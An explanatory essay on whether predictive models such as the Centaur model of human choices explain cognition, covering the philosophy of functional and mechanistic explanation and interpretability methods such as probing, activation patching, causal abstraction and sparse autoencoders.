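Most personality questionnaires failed to predict what language models would do, but even a perfect prediction might leave the behaviour unexplained. In *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"* (2000), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that the regularities psychologists discover usually need explaining themselves. One of his examples was the McGurk effect, in which people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" often report hearing "da". Anyone who knows about the effect can predict this report, but the effect doesn't explain why someone heard "da", because it is just the tendency to hear "da" in these conditions.

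Cummins thought psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or understanding speech. They do this by breaking a capacity into simpler ones and showing how these combine, which he called functional analysis. The dual-route model, for instance, divides reading aloud into looking up known words and applying spelling-to-sound rules.

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest makes a similar point about AI in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. People used tide tables to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides, but the tables don't explain them. We also can't use a table to work out what the tides would be like if the moon were twice as heavy, as we can with Newton's theory of gravity. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes how researchers trained networks on simulated orbits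 that obeyed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics tasks, so they had apparently learned something closer to a table than to the laws.

### Centaur's predictions

Centaur is a good test case because it predicts human choices better than most psychological theories do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it from Llama 3.1, a language model with about 70 billion weights. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists the participant's choice and points on each trial. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. The training counted only errors in predicting participants'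 responses, not errors in predicting the instructions.

They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood,

$$NLL = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the participant actually made on trial $t$, and $T$ is the number of trials. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random between two options scores 0.69, and between three options 1.10.

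| Test | Centaur | Llama | Standard cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it gave participants' actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models, which scored 0.56. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it, and its internal activity predicted recordings of brain activity better than Llama's did.

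These results are impressive, but the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to one person's choices and then predict that person's later choices. Here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people's choices, but it could read each participant's earlier choices in the prompt and adjust to their habits. Part of its advantage may therefore come from learning about individuals during the task.

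### Letting Centaur choose for itself

All the scores in the table come from predicting one choice at a time, with the participant's earlier behaviour as input. A model can do this well and still behave nothing like a person when it generates its own choices. Suppose someone picks one slot machine for 52 trials and another for the next 48, because the second has become the better one. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. Its one error is the switch, which is the only choice that showed learning. When the same model generates its own choices, it never switches, whatever it wins or loses.

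Binz and colleagues knew of this problem and ran Centaur on its own in three tasks. In one, the two-step task, a player chooses a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet and then looks for treasure there. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure, others consider which planet each ship usually flies to, and many do some of both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) agrees that Centaur reproduces the pattern of people's suboptimal choices on this task, but counts this as a functional resemblance and not a structural one, since the strategies simply emerge as the network computes its output.

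Namazova and colleagues got worse results in other tasks. In the first, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted other players' choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama switched more convincingly. The players in this comparison were simulations of a standard learning model, so the result doesn't directly compare Centaur with people, though people do switch a few trials after such a swap.

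In the second task, the horizon task, players have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.12 points against 52.78) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found no human-like effect of the number of choices, and no comparable improvement over the six trials. A player can earn a normal total without showing either pattern, so the rewards are consistent with both reports. The findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. To settle the matter, somebody would have to run both analyses on the same simulated games.

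The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Players must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, and a cognitive model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

### Predicting choices without the task

If Centaur relies on habits in people's choices, it should predict fairly well even without knowing what the task is. Xie and Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. When they removed the task information, Centaur still beat the cognitive models. When they removed the history of choices instead, it did worse than the cognitive models in some tasks. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the way each human choice depends on the previous one.

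Liu and Ding went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), testing Centaur on three altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. With the instructions removed, Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With everything removed except the choices, it did better on two. When the instructions were replaced with one to choose the letter J every time, Centaur mostly did not follow it and again did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of the text other than the choices.

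Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. The third version is weak evidence for this, because the transcript showed a participant who kept choosing other letters. Anyone asked to predict this participant's choices would quickly decide that the instruction didn't matter. Using earlier choices isn't a mistake either, since people do have habits. The experiments are better evidence for a narrower conclusion. When psychologists design a task to study, for example, how people weigh several cues, they want a model of that process. A model that can outperform the standard theories without seeing the cues did not get its score by modelling that process, even if its predictions are excellent.

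### Other objections and the authors' answers

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's memory and response times and found that both differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In one test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, even though its training data include an experiment on remembering digits. Training on people's answers can teach a network to copy their mistakes in a familiar setting, but it doesn't give the network a small memory, because the whole list remains in the prompt and attention heads can fetch any part of it.

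*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, raises three objections. Centaur has not faced severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. It lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. And even if it passed severe tests, it is unclear what anyone would have learned about the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) likewise sees Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

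Binz and colleagues addressed some of this in their original paper. They let Centaur play by itself, which they considered a much stronger test than prediction. They also checked that it doesn't predict all behaviour equally well. In a game where players had to guess the moves of either a person or an artificial agent, Centaur guessed 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones, and people had shown the same difference. In the published version, they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, though Pirolli notes that an earlier draft had claimed more. Binz said on publication that other researchers needed to validate the model, as Whalen reports in *groundbreaking new ai trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*.

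These answers address the third objection better than the first two. A network can be useful without being a finished theory, but the card-sorting and memory tests count against the separate claim that it behaves like a person. In Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Katherine Storrs, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Auckland, thought the paper made some unjustified sweeping claims but that the work might prove scientifically useful in the long run.

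### From a good predictor to a readable model

Binz and colleagues' best argument for Centaur's scientific value is an example of its use. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy in words. According to its description, participants chose the product with more positive ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this strategy fitted the data better than the three in the original study. But its score on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, so people's choices were more predictable than the strategy implied.

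Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. In each one, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people didn't use the reliable expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

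The researchers used Centaur to find out how much was left to predict and where to look. The explanation is the weighted average, which a reader can understand and apply to a new pair of products. Once the researchers had it, they no longer needed Centaur for this task. Rakover had argued that an understandable theory would make an opaque predictor unnecessary, and the purpose here was to find such a theory.

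*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025), which *Nature* published alongside the Centaur paper, describes networks with only one to four recurrent units, trained to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. Feedback lets these networks retain information from earlier trials. They often predicted choices better than standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks.

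A network this small can be read. If it has a single unit, everything it remembers about past trials is one number, its current preference between the options. An investigator can plot how much this number changes after a reward, for each value it might have had before. Many standard cognitive models use the rule

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the value of an option, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 1, a value of 0.2 rises by 0.24 and a value of 0.8 rises by 0.06. The plot is a straight line whose slope gives the learning rate. If the network's plot bends instead, the learning rate depends on the current preference, which the standard rule doesn't allow. Ji-An and colleagues found departures of this kind.

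Nobody can interpret Centaur, which covers 160 experiments, but an investigator can state what each tiny network does on the one task it covers. Ji-An and colleagues also applied their method to artificial agents that had learned how to learn from rewards, so one trained network served as an interpretable model of another. A psychologist who wants to explain networks is looking for this kind of model, but it models only the agent's choices, and the agent might reach them in another way.

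### Behaving alike and working alike

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often ignore the possibility that a model behaves like people without working like the mind. A model that works like the mind should behave like people, but concluding from humanlike behaviour that a model works like the mind is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like arguing that it must have rained because the street is wet. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one has gears and the other a microchip, so nobody could learn about the gears by studying the chip.

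They also find that researchers are inconsistent, because they count a network's successes as evidence of similar workings but don't count its failures as evidence of different ones. Anyone who believes that similar behaviour goes with similar workings should take a clear mismatch in behaviour as evidence that the network works differently. But when tiny changes to a picture of a panda make a network call it a gibbon, researchers tend to say that the network needs better training.

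#### Two networks, one behaviour

Very simple networks can produce the same behaviour by different procedures. One example is the "exclusive or" task, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Network A uses the standard solution, in which one hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, the other comes on when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. In Network B, one hidden unit comes on when only the first input is on, the other comes on when only the second is, and the output unit adds their signals.

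| Inputs | A: "either" | A: "both" | B: "first only" | B: "second only" | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks have the same number of units in the same arrangement, take the same number of steps and give the same output for every input. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could predict both perfectly without knowing which was which. But their outputs differ if an investigator switches off the second hidden unit in each. Network A then also responds when both inputs are on, while Network B responds only to the first input by itself.

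New inputs can also tell A and B apart. Suppose A's "either" unit comes on when the inputs add up to more than 0.5 and its "both" unit when they add up to more than 1.5, while B's hidden units come on when one input exceeds the other by more than 0.5. If both inputs are 0.6, A's output comes on and B's stays off. So behaviour can sometimes reveal a difference in procedure, but only if the experimenter tests inputs outside the familiar cases. Some different procedures give the same output for every input. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time always gives the same total as working out $n(n+1)/2$.

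#### How much a match is worth

Guest and Martin are right about the logic, but scientists rarely claim to deduce their theories from data. Nearly all evidence for a theory consists of observations that the theory would lead us to expect. What matters is how likely those observations would be if the theory were false. Let $H$ be the claim that a model works like the mind and $E$ the finding that it behaves like people. Bayes' rule gives

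$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

Suppose the odds that a model works like the mind are 1 to 9 before any test, and that a model that does would match people's behaviour with a probability of 0.9. If models that work differently would match with a probability of 0.6, a match improves the odds only to 1 to 6. If they would match with a probability of 0.05, a match raises the odds to 2 to 1. This is why Bowers and colleagues ask for severe tests, which models that work differently would probably fail. Guest and Martin accept that writing that a matching model "may" work like the mind turns the inference into a claim about probability, but they warn that readers can still conclude that it does.

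In practice, ordinary tests of fit often distinguish poorly between models. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues report in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that image networks with different architectures and training goals predict behaviour and brain activity about equally well. At most one of these designs can be how human vision works, so a network can easily match the data for other reasons. Centaur's results without instructions support the same conclusion. If a model can beat the cognitive models on a task without being given the instructions, beating them is weak evidence about how people do that task. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing several models, or versions of one model with parts removed, to find which features a match depends on.

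In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest extend the criticism from single models to the field. They argue that psychology has weak theoretical foundations and that AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. They warn psychologists against three traps, which Radboud University summarises as taking AI systems for minds, taking prediction for theory and trying to automate cognitive science. They suggest studying the scope and limits of computational models of cognition, and they don't want the two fields to separate.

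Their warning about prediction follows from the points above. Their claim that AI systems can never reach human-level cognition is much stronger and needs a separate argument, which they base on their earlier research. That claim also makes little difference to how we explain networks, because there is a fact about whether Network A detects "both" or "second only" even though it is certainly not a mind.

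### The case for putting prediction first

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychologists should give prediction priority over explanation. They complained that the field had produced many intricate theories of mental mechanisms that could hardly predict what people would do next. One reason was overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in one dataset and then fails on another. A researcher who tries several analyses and publishes the one that works is overfitting too, even if the final model is simple. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended adopting practices from machine learning, above all using large samples and testing models on data not used to build them.

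They also doubted that behaviour always has a short explanation. If thousands of small influences determine what someone does, a theory with three or four causes may be easy to understand but nearly useless for prediction. A theory that describes the real causes can also predict worse than a cruder one, because researchers have to estimate its details from limited data. They expected more attention to prediction to lead to better explanations in the end.

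The comparison with Centaur supports part of this case. The cognitive model for slot machines scored 0.98 when the task gained a third option, not much better than guessing. Psychologists could understand that model, but it didn't capture what people do in a slightly different game. An explanation that only works for the data it came from is a weak one, so prediction on new data is a good test for psychological models. This doesn't show that passing the test is enough to explain behaviour, and Yarkoni and Westfall's strongest arguments don't depend on that claim.

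The case is weaker still for a network. Predicting people is difficult and therefore valuable, but anyone who has a network's weights can predict its outputs without error by running a copy, and this explains nothing. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. The investigator still lacks a description that is much simpler than the network but predicts what it will do, including after someone changes its inputs or its parts.

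### Whether a functional account needs a mechanism

Such a description could be a functional analysis of the kind Cummins had in mind. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that functional analyses are incomplete sketches of mechanisms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A functional analysis explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities that work together.
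2. It explains how a particular system works only if the system really has those simpler capacities, organised in that way.
3. A system has them only if its parts provide them.
4. The analysis leaves out which parts these are and how they do it. Adding this information turns it into a full mechanistic explanation.

On this view, psychologists can still use functional analyses, but they can't treat them as a separate kind of explanation that doesn't depend on facts about the parts.

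Daniel Weiskopf replied in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011) that good psychological models can explain by themselves. They describe real causal relations among psychological states, including how behaviour would change if one of those states were different. The states need not match the system's physical parts one to one, so a psychological model is not simply a mechanistic model with pieces missing. Lawrence Shapiro also defended the independence of functional explanation in *Mechanism or Bust?* (2017), without relying on the familiar point that different mechanisms can perform the same function.

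These positions are hard to test on brains because nobody knows all the parts, but we know every part of Networks A and B. In Network A, both inputs feed both hidden units with a weight of 1. The "either" unit turns on when its total input is above 0.5, and the "both" unit when its total is above 1.5. The "either" unit feeds the output unit with a weight of 1 and the "both" unit feeds it with a weight of −1, and the output unit turns on above 0.5. The functional analysis "detect either, detect both, and subtract" is true of Network A and false of Network B, although the two behave the same way on the task. The difference lies entirely in their hidden units. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore correct. Anyone who offers the analysis as an account of how Network A works is making a claim about its internal workings, and facts about those workings can refute it.

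Premise 4 is less convincing. According to the functional analysis, Network A stays off when both inputs are on because the "both" signal cancels the "either" signal. This completely answers the question of why the network stays off, and it also lets us predict what will happen if the "both" signal fails. The answer doesn't need the exact numbers, since replacing the weights of 1 with weights of 2 and doubling the thresholds would leave it unchanged. But the functional analysis can't tell us how much the connection from the "both" unit can weaken before the network starts making mistakes. For that we need the weights, which show that the network goes wrong once the −1 rises above −0.5. Thompson observes that an explanation concerns a particular phenomenon and not an object as a whole, and these two questions about the same network require different amounts of detail.

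Weiskopf's point about parts is also easy to test by adding a layer to Network A between the hidden units and the output. One of the layer's two units holds twice the "either" signal plus the "both" signal, and the other holds the sum of the two signals. The output unit takes twice the first and subtracts three times the second, which gives the same answers as before. Neither unit in the new layer stands for "both", so to remove the "both" signal at this stage, an investigator has to lower the two units together, each by 1. When both inputs are on, the units hold 3 and 2, and the output unit receives 6 − 6 = 0. Lowering them to 2 and 1 gives the output unit 4 − 3 = 1, and it comes on, as the functional analysis predicts.

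A psychological state can be real and have effects without being any single unit. This supports Weiskopf against anyone who expects to find one part for each state. It is a weaker objection to Piccinini and Craver, who can accept a pattern over several units as a component. If they do, they and Weiskopf disagree mainly about whether to call the functional analysis a sketch or an explanation, and that choice makes little difference to the study of networks.

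The reading network of 1993 is a harder case because it was trained. Plaut and McClelland couldn't tell from its weights alone whether it used one route or two. But for Piccinini and Craver, a description of a mechanism must show how the parts are organised to do the job, and a list of weights doesn't show that. Plaut and McClelland knew what to test for when they removed hidden units because they had the rival functional analyses. A large language model has far too many possible patterns to check by hand, so an investigator needs exact conditions for saying that a simple model is true of the network's insides. The theory of causal abstraction tries to provide those conditions.

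## How interpretability methods test a psychological model

A psychological model doesn't describe a network's physical parts, so measurements inside the network can't contradict it until someone specifies which parts of the network its terms refer to. Suppose a psychologist proposes that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them. To test this, an investigator has to choose an internal state that might represent that first sum, then predict what the network will do if that state changes. If the prediction is wrong, either the proposal is wrong or the investigator chose the wrong state.

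In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide interpretability methods into those that only observe a network and those that alter it. Probing only observes, so it can show that a partial sum is present in the activations but not that the network uses it. Interventions can show that it does, and causal abstraction uses interventions to test a whole procedure.

### Reading sentence structure from activations

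To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its activations and fits a small model that predicts some property from those activations. The network's weights stay fixed. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses a probe to look for sentence structure in the language models ELMo and BERT. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree whose links join grammatically related words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", a link joins "chef" to "was", because the chef was out of food. The path from "was" to "store" has four links, although the two words are next to each other in the sentence.

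Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the lists of activations for two words. The structural probe measures the distance between the words as

$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$$

where $B$ is a table of numbers that the probe learns. Multiplying by $B$ picks out some combinations of the activations and ignores the rest. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probe's distance and $t_{ij}$ the number of links between the two words in a tree drawn by people. For a sentence of $n$ words, the probe's error is

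$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}|t_{ij}-p_{ij}|$$

and training looks for the $B$ that makes the total error over all sentences as small as possible. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researcher connects its words by the shortest possible set of links.

Suppose the activations are (0, 0, 4) for "chef", (1, 0, −3) for "was" and (0, 1.73, −3) for "store". The squared distance from "was" is 50 to "chef" and 4 to "store", so "was" is closer to "store", although it is closer to "chef" in the tree. If $B$ keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, the squared distance becomes 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 4 from "was" to "store". These match the path lengths in the tree. The example also suggests why squared distances suit trees. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances add up along a path if each step is at right angles to the others, just as links add up in a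 tree.

Hewitt and Manning found such a $B$ for both ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. One baseline was a layer of ELMo that codes each word without its neighbours. A probe trained on parsed sentences might learn to parse them by itself, but the same probe could not do so from isolated words, so the two networks must have contributed to the parsing. The trees were imperfect, and *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, notes that the probe sometimes attached "the" to a verb. But in the introduction's example sentences, the verb stayed close to its subject even with several other nouns in between.

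It is less clear that the probe found syntax. Words that are close together or related in meaning are often linked grammatically, so a probe could get many links right without any grammar. Researchers usually keep syntactic probes small so that they don't "dig" for information, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) puts it. That study tested trained probes on grammatical but meaningless sentences, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes usually still beat the baselines but did worse than on ordinary sentences, so meaning had accounted for part of their success. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether probes also depend on how far apart two words are, how deep they are in the syntax tree and how predictable they are. The paper describes it as unclear whether probes identify abstract syntax or rely on such cues.

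Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Later layers may carry along much of the information in the input even if the network doesn't need it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. A probe can read the sum of the first two from its activations, but the network doesn't use this sum to produce the answer. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the study's tests of BERT on a reasoning task, where probes succeeded at almost every location but changing the activations had the predicted effect at only a few.

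### Removing and swapping activations

The direct way to find out whether a network uses an activation is to change the activation. Neuropsychologists have long relied on brain injuries, which make similar changes by accident. If one patient can read made-up words but not exception words, and another can do the reverse, their injuries seem to have damaged different systems. Psychologists cite such pairs of patients in support of the dual-route model. Plaut and McClelland lesioned their reading network by removing hidden units one at a time. A researcher can choose exactly where to damage a network, leave the rest intact, undo the damage, and repeat the experiment at every other site.

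Even precise lesions can be uninformative. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understand. They simulated the chip, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only some of the games. Each transistor does a small job, such as one step in an addition, that one game may need and another may not. An investigator who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that the chip has special transistors for Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

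This objection is strong against inferring what a part does from what goes wrong without it, but weaker against testing a procedure that somebody has already proposed. Sorting transistors by game fails because games are not among the operations a processor is built from. If an engineer proposed that a group of transistors adds two numbers, lesions and measurements could support or refute that. Plaut and McClelland were closer to the engineer's position because they had two rival accounts of reading to test.

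Another drawback of removal is that setting an activation to zero can put a network into a state it never normally enters. For example, an adding network might have one unit that is always at 10. Its output unit starts from a bias of 10, adds the three numbers and subtracts the constant unit's activation, so the answers are correct. If the constant unit is set to 0, every answer is 10 too high. This makes the unit look essential to addition, even though it carries no information about the numbers.

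The alternative, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, is to replace an activation with the value it takes when the network processes a different input. In the imaginary network this would have no effect, because the unit is at 10 for every input. The swap gives the unit a value that really occurs, although the combination of that value with the rest of the network's state may still be unusual. Also, if two units each carry enough information to produce the answer, changing only one may have no effect, and an investigator who tests them separately would then think that neither matters.

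The main advantage of a swap is that the investigator knows what the new value is supposed to mean, so they can use a hypothesis to predict the new output. A lesion usually tests only whether performance gets worse.

### Testing a whole procedure

Causal abstraction makes this prediction exact. Its users treat the network and the proposed procedure as two causal models, each of which consists of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a system to carry out a procedure. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the procedure. A translation $\tau$ turns any state of the network into values for the procedure's variables, and $\omega$ turns an intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the procedure. The procedure is an abstraction of the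 network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention under consideration. In words, altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as altering the procedure in the corresponding way and running that.

The translation normally discards detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, breaks it into three operations: leaving out some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. An investigator merges variables by treating two units as jointly holding one sum, and merges values by recording only whether a unit is on or off. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* adds that a procedure is an abstraction of a network only under the alignment somebody has chosen between them.

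*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first forms $x+y$ and then adds $z$. The investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activation that supposedly holds $x+y$. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 9.
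3. Run the base input again, but put the recorded activation in place of the original one.
4. Compare the answer with the hypothesis's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If (4, 5, 6) is the base and (1, 2, 3) the source, the prediction is 3 + 6 = 9. The investigator repeats this for a set $D$ of pairs of inputs, and the score is the share of matches:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[L_{\text{swap}}(b,s)=H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big]$$

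Here $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and the term in the sum is 1 if the network's output after the swap equals the predicted output and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this score interchange intervention accuracy. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same kind of swap to study how a Llama language model reasons about things that come in cycles.

The scores are easiest to interpret for networks simple enough to understand completely. The table shows three networks that add whole numbers from 1 to 10 without error. All their weights are 1, except that one unit in Network D has no connection to the output. The scores cover every pair of inputs.

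| Network | Hidden units | Output adds | Score for $x+y$ | Score for $x$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $x+y$; $z$ | both units | 100% | 10% |
| D | $x$; $y+z$; $x+y$ | the first two units | 6.7% | 100% |
| E | $x$; $y$; $z$ | all three units | 100% | 100% |

Probing gives a misleading result on network D, a version of the network whose third unit holds $x+y$ exactly. A probe would find $x+y$ there, but swapping that unit never changes the output. When the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the network still outputs 6 instead of 12. It scores 6.7% rather than zero only because some pairs of inputs happen to have the same $x+y$.

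Network E's hidden layer has not added any numbers, but if the investigator treats its first two units together as the location of $x+y$, every swap gives the predicted answer, because the output depends on $x$ and $y$ only through their sum. The last column distinguishes Network C from Network E. In Network E, an investigator can swap $x$ and leave $y$ unchanged. Network C has no unit for $x$, and if the investigator swaps the unit for $x+y$ instead, the prediction is correct only when the two inputs have the same $y$. To establish that a network has already added two numbers, an investigator therefore needs one test that succeeds for the sum and another that fails for the separate numbers.

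### When only some of the swaps match

In a trained network, the supposed partial sum may be a pattern over many units, so an investigator doesn't know in advance what to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search. The method rotates the activations onto new axes, swaps values along a few of them, then rotates the activations back and lets the network continue. It learns the rotation for which the effects of these swaps best match what the hypothesis predicts.

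Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this search on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 1 to 10, without error. Up to layer 4, they could swap the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. In between, $x+y$ matched better than $x+z$ or $y+z$, probably because the model processes its input from left to right, so $x$ is available when it processes $y$ but $z$ is not. Even $x+y$ matched only some of the time, so no single partial sum describes the middle layers accurately. The model seems to move gradually from separate numbers to a total.

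The hypothesis that the model has the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones. This hypothesis specifies no intermediate steps, so testing it means replacing everything that affects the answer with its counterpart from another input. That replacement must produce the other input's answer, however the network works. A high score is therefore little evidence for a hypothesis unless the hypothesis could have failed the test.

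Correct behaviour doesn't guarantee a high score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables with 16 possible swaps each, making 32 in all. In six of these, the network's output differed from the algorithm's, so the score was 81.25%.

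Pîslar and colleagues point out that a hypothesis that scores 81% or 70% might be mostly right or completely misleading. They therefore let different hypotheses cover different inputs, and report how many inputs a non-trivial hypothesis covers at a given level of accuracy. In a second task, on true-or-false logic, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs if every swap had to match, while one combination of hypotheses covered 75%. This is more informative than an average score. However, their procedure assigns inputs to a hypothesis according to how well the swaps worked, so some of the improvement may come from selecting favourable cases. The result would be more convincing if somebody could say what the inputs in each group have in common and then predict the group of a new input.

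### Finding parts without a hypothesis

For most of what a large language model does, nobody has a list of plausible procedures to test, so researchers also look for meaningful parts first. Single units are poor candidates, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature instead as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions by learning to rebuild each activation pattern $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a long list. In a common version, training minimises

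$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt pattern, $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, which is never negative, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. Circuit tracing goes on to ask how features affect one another. It replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, and for a given prompt it calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the model, because the substitute only approximates it. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement of Texas with California was a check on such a hypothesis.

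These methods can overlook features that matter. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs at once, some simple and others that required combining several parts of the input. The networks learned all of them equally well, but simple features and features learned early usually accounted for more of the variation in the hidden activations than complex or late ones.

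For example, suppose a hidden layer represents a simple feature as 3 or −3 on one unit and a complex feature as 1 or −1 on another, with each value equally common. The output layer can read both features without error by checking the sign. But the simple feature accounts for 90% of the variance, because its variance is 9 and the complex feature's is 1. Two inputs that differ only in the simple feature have hidden patterns 6 apart, while two that differ only in the complex feature have patterns 2 apart. A researcher who compares the patterns will be misled into thinking that the network mostly represents the simple feature. A sparse autoencoder that ignores the complex feature can still reconstruct 90% of the variance, so training only weakly favors including it.

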